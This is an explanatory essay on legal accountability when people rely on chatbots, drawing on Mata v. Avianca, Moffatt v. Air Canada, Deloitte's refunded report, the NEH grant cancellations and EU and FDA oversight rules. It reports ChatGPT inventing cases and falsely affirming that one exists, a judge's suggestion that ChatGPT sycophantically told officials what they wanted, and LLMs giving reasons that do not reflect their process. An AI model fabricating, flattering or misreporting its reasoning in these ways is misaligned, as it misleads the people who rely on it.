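Judges, a tribunal and a government department have had to decide who is accountable for decisions that people made with a chatbot's help. Nobody can calculate an error rate from these cases, because they became public when an answer was wrong, someone noticed, and that person had a reason to complain. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that 26 of 492 footnotes in a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency were incorrect (5%), and that AI had invented at least 6 of the 67 sources in South Africa's draft AI policy (9%). These percentages don't show how common such errors are in general, because both documents made the news for containing them.

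| Case | Who relied on the AI | Who could have checked | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (US, 2023): invented court decisions | A lawyer, and the colleague who signed his work | Both lawyers, in a legal database | Both lawyers and their firm, $5,000 jointly |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024): wrong advice about a refund | A customer | The airline, or the customer by following a link | The airline, C$812.02 |
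| Deloitte Australia (2025): false references in a report | Deloitte's staff, then the department that received the report | Deloitte's reviewers | Deloitte, over A$97,000; the government bore the rest of the cost |
| *ACLS v. NEH* (US, 2026): cancelled research grants | Two government officials | The officials, by reading the applications | Grant holders lost funding; the court ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations |

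### Lawyers who cited invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a serving cart had injured his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit, but he had limited access to federal cases through his firm's research service, so he used ChatGPT, which he thought was a kind of search engine.

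In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, the judge, Castel (2023), describes the lawyer Schwartz's conversation with ChatGPT. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue his position, and it gave a general reply that cited no cases. He then asked for supporting case law, specific rulings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Castel quotes no prompt in which Schwartz asked whether the argument was sound. Because Schwartz was not admitted to practise in Castel's court, his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing. LoDuca checked its style but read none of the cases it cited.

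Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the decisions, *Varghese*, was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. The evidence doesn't establish that this reply misled him, because the screenshots are undated and he gave conflicting accounts. His first suggested that he had asked before submitting the material. In his second, he said he had asked only after the judge threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the case was fake.

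The replies Schwartz received were worthless as a check because they came from the same source as the claim. He also made a better check by looking for the full text of *Varghese* elsewhere, but he didn't tell the court that he couldn't find it.

Judge Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool. But under Rule 11 of the US federal court rules, a lawyer who submits a document certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry. Because Castel had raised sanctions himself, he also had to find bad faith, not just careless research. He based that finding partly on LoDuca's failure to make any inquiry and Schwartz's silence about the missing case. Avianca's lawyers had reported on 15 March 2023 that they could not find the decisions, but Schwartz did not admit until 25 May that ChatGPT had produced them. The case therefore does not show that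 courts punish over-reliance alone.

The two lawyers and their firm had to pay $5,000 and write to their client and to the judges named on the fake decisions. Avianca's lawyers, who had done the checking, did not ask for their costs.

### An airline that blamed its chatbot

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother's death and asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply within 90 days of buying a ticket, even if they had already travelled. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

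In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had committed negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website.

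The chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct policy, which could have protected Moffatt. Rivers nevertheless found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the reply, because Air Canada had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another.

Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, describes the ruling as a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada also presented a weak defence, as it did not explain how the chatbot worked or supply the contract terms it relied on. The chatbot may not have been an LLM, since Moffatt used it in early November 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

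Schwartz and Moffatt both accepted a chatbot's false statement, but Schwartz owed the court a professional duty to check, while Moffatt was a customer of the company that ran the chatbot. The production manager's situation differs from both because she uses her employer's assistant for her employer's business. If stopping machine 7 delays an order, the customer will normally make any claim against the company. Whether the company then disciplines her or seeks money from the assistant's supplier depends on employment law and the company's contracts.

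### A partial refund for a flawed report

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review an IT system used to enforce benefit recipients' obligations. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) explained that the employment department had agreed to the use of an AI tool to analyse computer code. Before delivering the report, Deloitte's staff also used AI for the seemingly clerical tasks of shortening a summary of a court case and completing and formatting citations from a list of sources.

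Deloitte's published report contained three references to nonexistent works and an invented quotation from a court judgment, according to Tadros and Karp (2025), in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. An academic noticed errors and told a journalist. In questions that the department released with Rishniw (2025), *Urgent response requested*, the journalist pointed out that the report cited one nonexistent book on five different pages. The report also cited a real article under the wrong title to support software design principles, although the article criticised excessive conditions on benefits. Misusing the article in this way was more than a formatting error, though Deloitte maintained that the corrections did not affect its findings.

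Deloitte had a procedure for preventing such errors and had trained everyone on the team to review AI output against source materials. Its September letter states that staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology the following month, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The letters do not give enough detail to establish whether staff tried to check and failed, as the first suggests, or did not check properly, as the second suggests.

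The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' complaint also concerned accountability. Rishniw, a deputy secretary, wrote that Deloitte had apologised for the errors without telling the department that AI had caused them. She demanded repayment of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded over A$97,000 of a contract worth about A$440,000, or roughly 22%. iAfrica gives the refund as $290,000, but it probably confused the refund with the value of the whole contract, which is close to that figure in US dollars. The department replaced the already corrected report again in February 2026, according to its *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

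Other organisations withdrew documents in 2026. The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations* describes a study by consultants at EY in Canada that contained made-up data, which was found by GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software. Constantin (2026), in *KPMG pulled its AI report after UBS, the NHS, and others said*, reports that KPMG withdrew a study after several organisations denied its claims about their use of AI. After South Africa withdrew its draft policy, the responsible minister promised consequences for the people who had drafted and checked it.

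Outsiders caught the errors in the lawyers' filing and in Deloitte's, EY's and KPMG's reports. No opposing lawyer or cited academic will read a factory manager's analysis of stoppages. If the assistant uses totals where she needs averages, the mistake is therefore less likely to become public, even if such mistakes are common.

### Research grants labelled by ChatGPT

A case decided in 2026 is closer to data analysis, though it involved a standard prompt rather than a conversation and had no charts. In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and others sued. In May 2026, McMahon ruled against the government in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026).

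Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities had already rated each grant by its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), among other subjects that the new administration opposed. Justin Fox, an official in the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), then looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "not applicable". For each grant, he gave ChatGPT a short description from a spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to begin its answer with "Yes" or "No" and use fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

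ChatGPT answered "Yes" for a history of how the plastics industry had influenced building codes. It also answered "Yes" for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, because the project would provide insight into Jewish thought. The words "at all" set a very low threshold. ChatGPT was given no definition, so it used its own, much as the production manager's assistant uses its own method of counting lost minutes.

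McMahon, quoted by Techdirt (2026), also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred from the repeated requests that the officials wanted reasons to cancel grants. Sycophancy makes this plausible, but the wording of the prompt alone could explain many of the answers. Researchers could test this by running the same descriptions with a definition of DEI and a neutral question. The spreadsheets are available through ACLS, which links to the material released by the court.

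The government argued that ChatGPT, not its officials, had classified the grants by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this, writing that "there is no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT" (quoted in SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*). DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion.

The judge found that the cancellations violated constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and that DOGE had no legal authority to choose which grants to end. Perfectly accurate labels would not have fixed those faults. Her ruling does not make the government liable for ChatGPT's mistakes as such, but it establishes that officials in this case could not use the software as an excuse.

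LCW's *Court Strikes Down Grant Terminations Driven by DOGE Review Process* reports that the court ordered the government to withdraw the cancellations. RSN's *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional* adds that the court did not require the government to pay the grant money immediately. Some of the researchers said they had taken leave from their jobs as a condition of their grants. They had therefore borne much of the harm from a decision they had no part in. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* lists the case as ongoing.

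### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The judges applied general rules about lawyers, companies and governments, but the European Union's AI Act contains rules written for AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that assess creditworthiness, evaluate workers or serve as safety components in certain regulated products.

Article 14 is mainly about design. A provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people responsible for oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop it from running. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names.

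Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and tell employees before using it at their workplace.

An amending law, the 2026 Omnibus, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

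The production manager's assistant is probably not high-risk when it explains why a machine stopped. It could become high-risk if the company used it to evaluate individual workers, and her question about the two shifts is not far from that. It could also become high-risk if it were made part of a machine's safety system.

The investment experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that being aware of automation bias may not be enough to resist it. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not set a minimum share of errors that people must catch.

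### Compensation for defective software

The revised EU Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If it refuses, they can presume that the product was defective. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

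The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and loss of data that the owner does not use professionally. Only individuals can claim, and purely financial losses do not count, so the factory could not use it to recover the cost of an idle half-day. A worker might have a claim if the assistant wrongly reported that machine 7 was safe and the machine then injured him.

He would face the difficult question of whether the directive covers the assistant's answer, because it treats software as a product but not information as such. In 2021, under the older rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that an inaccurate health tip did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. A court could treat a chatbot's wrong answer like that tip, or as a malfunction of the software that produced it.

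The directive also does not determine whether a user was negligent, which national law still governs. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### What doctors must be able to review

Under a 2016 US law, some software for health professionals does not count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as one. One condition is that the software lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them. The exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images or gives advice directly to patients.

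The FDA explains how it interprets these conditions in guidance that it revised in January 2026. It recommends that software describe its intended use, the information it needs, how its method works and how developers tested it. The software should also point out missing or unusual patient data. In the FDA's view, software for urgent decisions does not meet the condition because a professional would not have time to review the advice.

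The previous version of the guidance expected exempt software to offer a list of options instead of a single recommendation. In the revision, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The guidance states the agency's current thinking and is not legally binding.

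The condition concerns what the software allows a professional to do, not whether she does it, and even physicians trained in AI did worse when the advice they received contained planted errors. Unlike a simple scoring formula, an LLM may also give reasons that don't reflect how it reached its answer. ChatGPT gave Schwartz what looked like a basis for his legal argument, with judges' names and case numbers. A doctor can independently review a recommendation only if she can trace it to something the model did not write, such as a test result or a published guideline.

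### Whether people can do the checking

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms. Green argues that people generally cannot do what these policies require. They accept wrong advice and override correct advice, and asking them to use their judgement does not reliably improve the result.

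Green also argues that oversight rules can do harm. A government can defend a flawed algorithm by pointing out that a person makes the final decision, then blame that person when the algorithm fails, which creates a legal version of the moral crumple zone. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all before they adopt it, and to present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and reject the plan.

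The cases in this section only partially support Green's claim about ability. LoDuca could have looked up a citation and Fox could have opened a grant application, but neither did. The production manager is a better example of what worries Green, because she can't see which calculation produced her chart. But public cases are a poor guide to how common each problem is, since outsiders are more likely to notice errors that are easy to check.

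One reply to Green is that oversight duties need not rest on the user's vigilance. The law can require an employer to train its staff and give them enough time, a supplier to show how the software calculated a figure, and both to monitor results. Articles 14 and 26 already contain duties of this kind. If the manager's screen did not show whether a bar was a total or an average, the supplier or the company would then be partly responsible for the failure, even though she made the final decision.

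This reply accepts much of Green's criticism, because it also moves responsibility from the individual to institutions. The reply and Green still differ over what an institution must prove. A company can run a training course, add a warning and appoint a supervisor without knowing whether these measures help anyone catch more errors. Deloitte had training and a review rule, but false references still reached its client.

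Monitoring could provide the missing evidence, but it takes effort. If one answer in 20 is wrong and the company checks 200 answers, it would find about ten errors, too few for a precise estimate of how often its managers notice them. Planting errors in a test would give a better estimate, as long as nobody acts on the planted answers. A regulator could ask for such results, although Article 14 does not explicitly require them.

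### What a record of the conversation should contain

The cases also show why records matter. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which became key evidence. Schwartz also had screenshots, but they were undated and could not show when he had questioned ChatGPT. Fox's spreadsheet let the court compare each description with the label and reason ChatGPT gave for it.

The AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. Deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Act gives a detailed list of what to log only for systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces. For other high-risk systems, the logs must help to identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The logging rules do not explicitly require a company to save the charts a user saw or her reasons for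 a decision, and they do not apply to assistants that are not high-risk.

A record that let someone reconstruct the decision about machine 7 would have to go further. The following list is a proposal, not a legal requirement:

| What to keep | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| All prompts and replies, with times | Whether she asked about the new batch before or after she decided |
| The version of the data | Whether the log included the night shift when she asked |
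| The code | Whether the software calculated totals or averages |
| The charts as she saw them | Whether the labels and axes could have misled her |
| The model version, its settings and any hidden instructions | Whether an update had changed how the assistant answers |
| Her reasons, and any checks outside the chat | Whether she relied on the charts or on the noise she had heard |

The company would have to keep the actual output, because the prompts and the model version would not be enough to recreate the charts later. Laban and colleagues found large differences between repeated runs of the same instruction. The company would also need a copy of the data, because someone might correct the stoppage log the following week.

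Her reasons are the hardest part to record well. If she writes them after the inspection, knowing the result may change what she remembers. Writing them before she stops the machine could cause a costly delay, though writing a single sentence might make her notice that she has no evidence about the cause. She might also write whatever would protect her from blame. The record would have to separate what she checked from what she believed, for instance with different entries for "listened to the machine" and "suspect the bearing".

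Complete records also let a company monitor its employees. If managers know a director may read every question, they may stop asking the ones that reveal uncertainty, including those that would expose an error. A company could reduce this risk by keeping full records only for costly or dangerous decisions, and by restricting who can open them and for how long.
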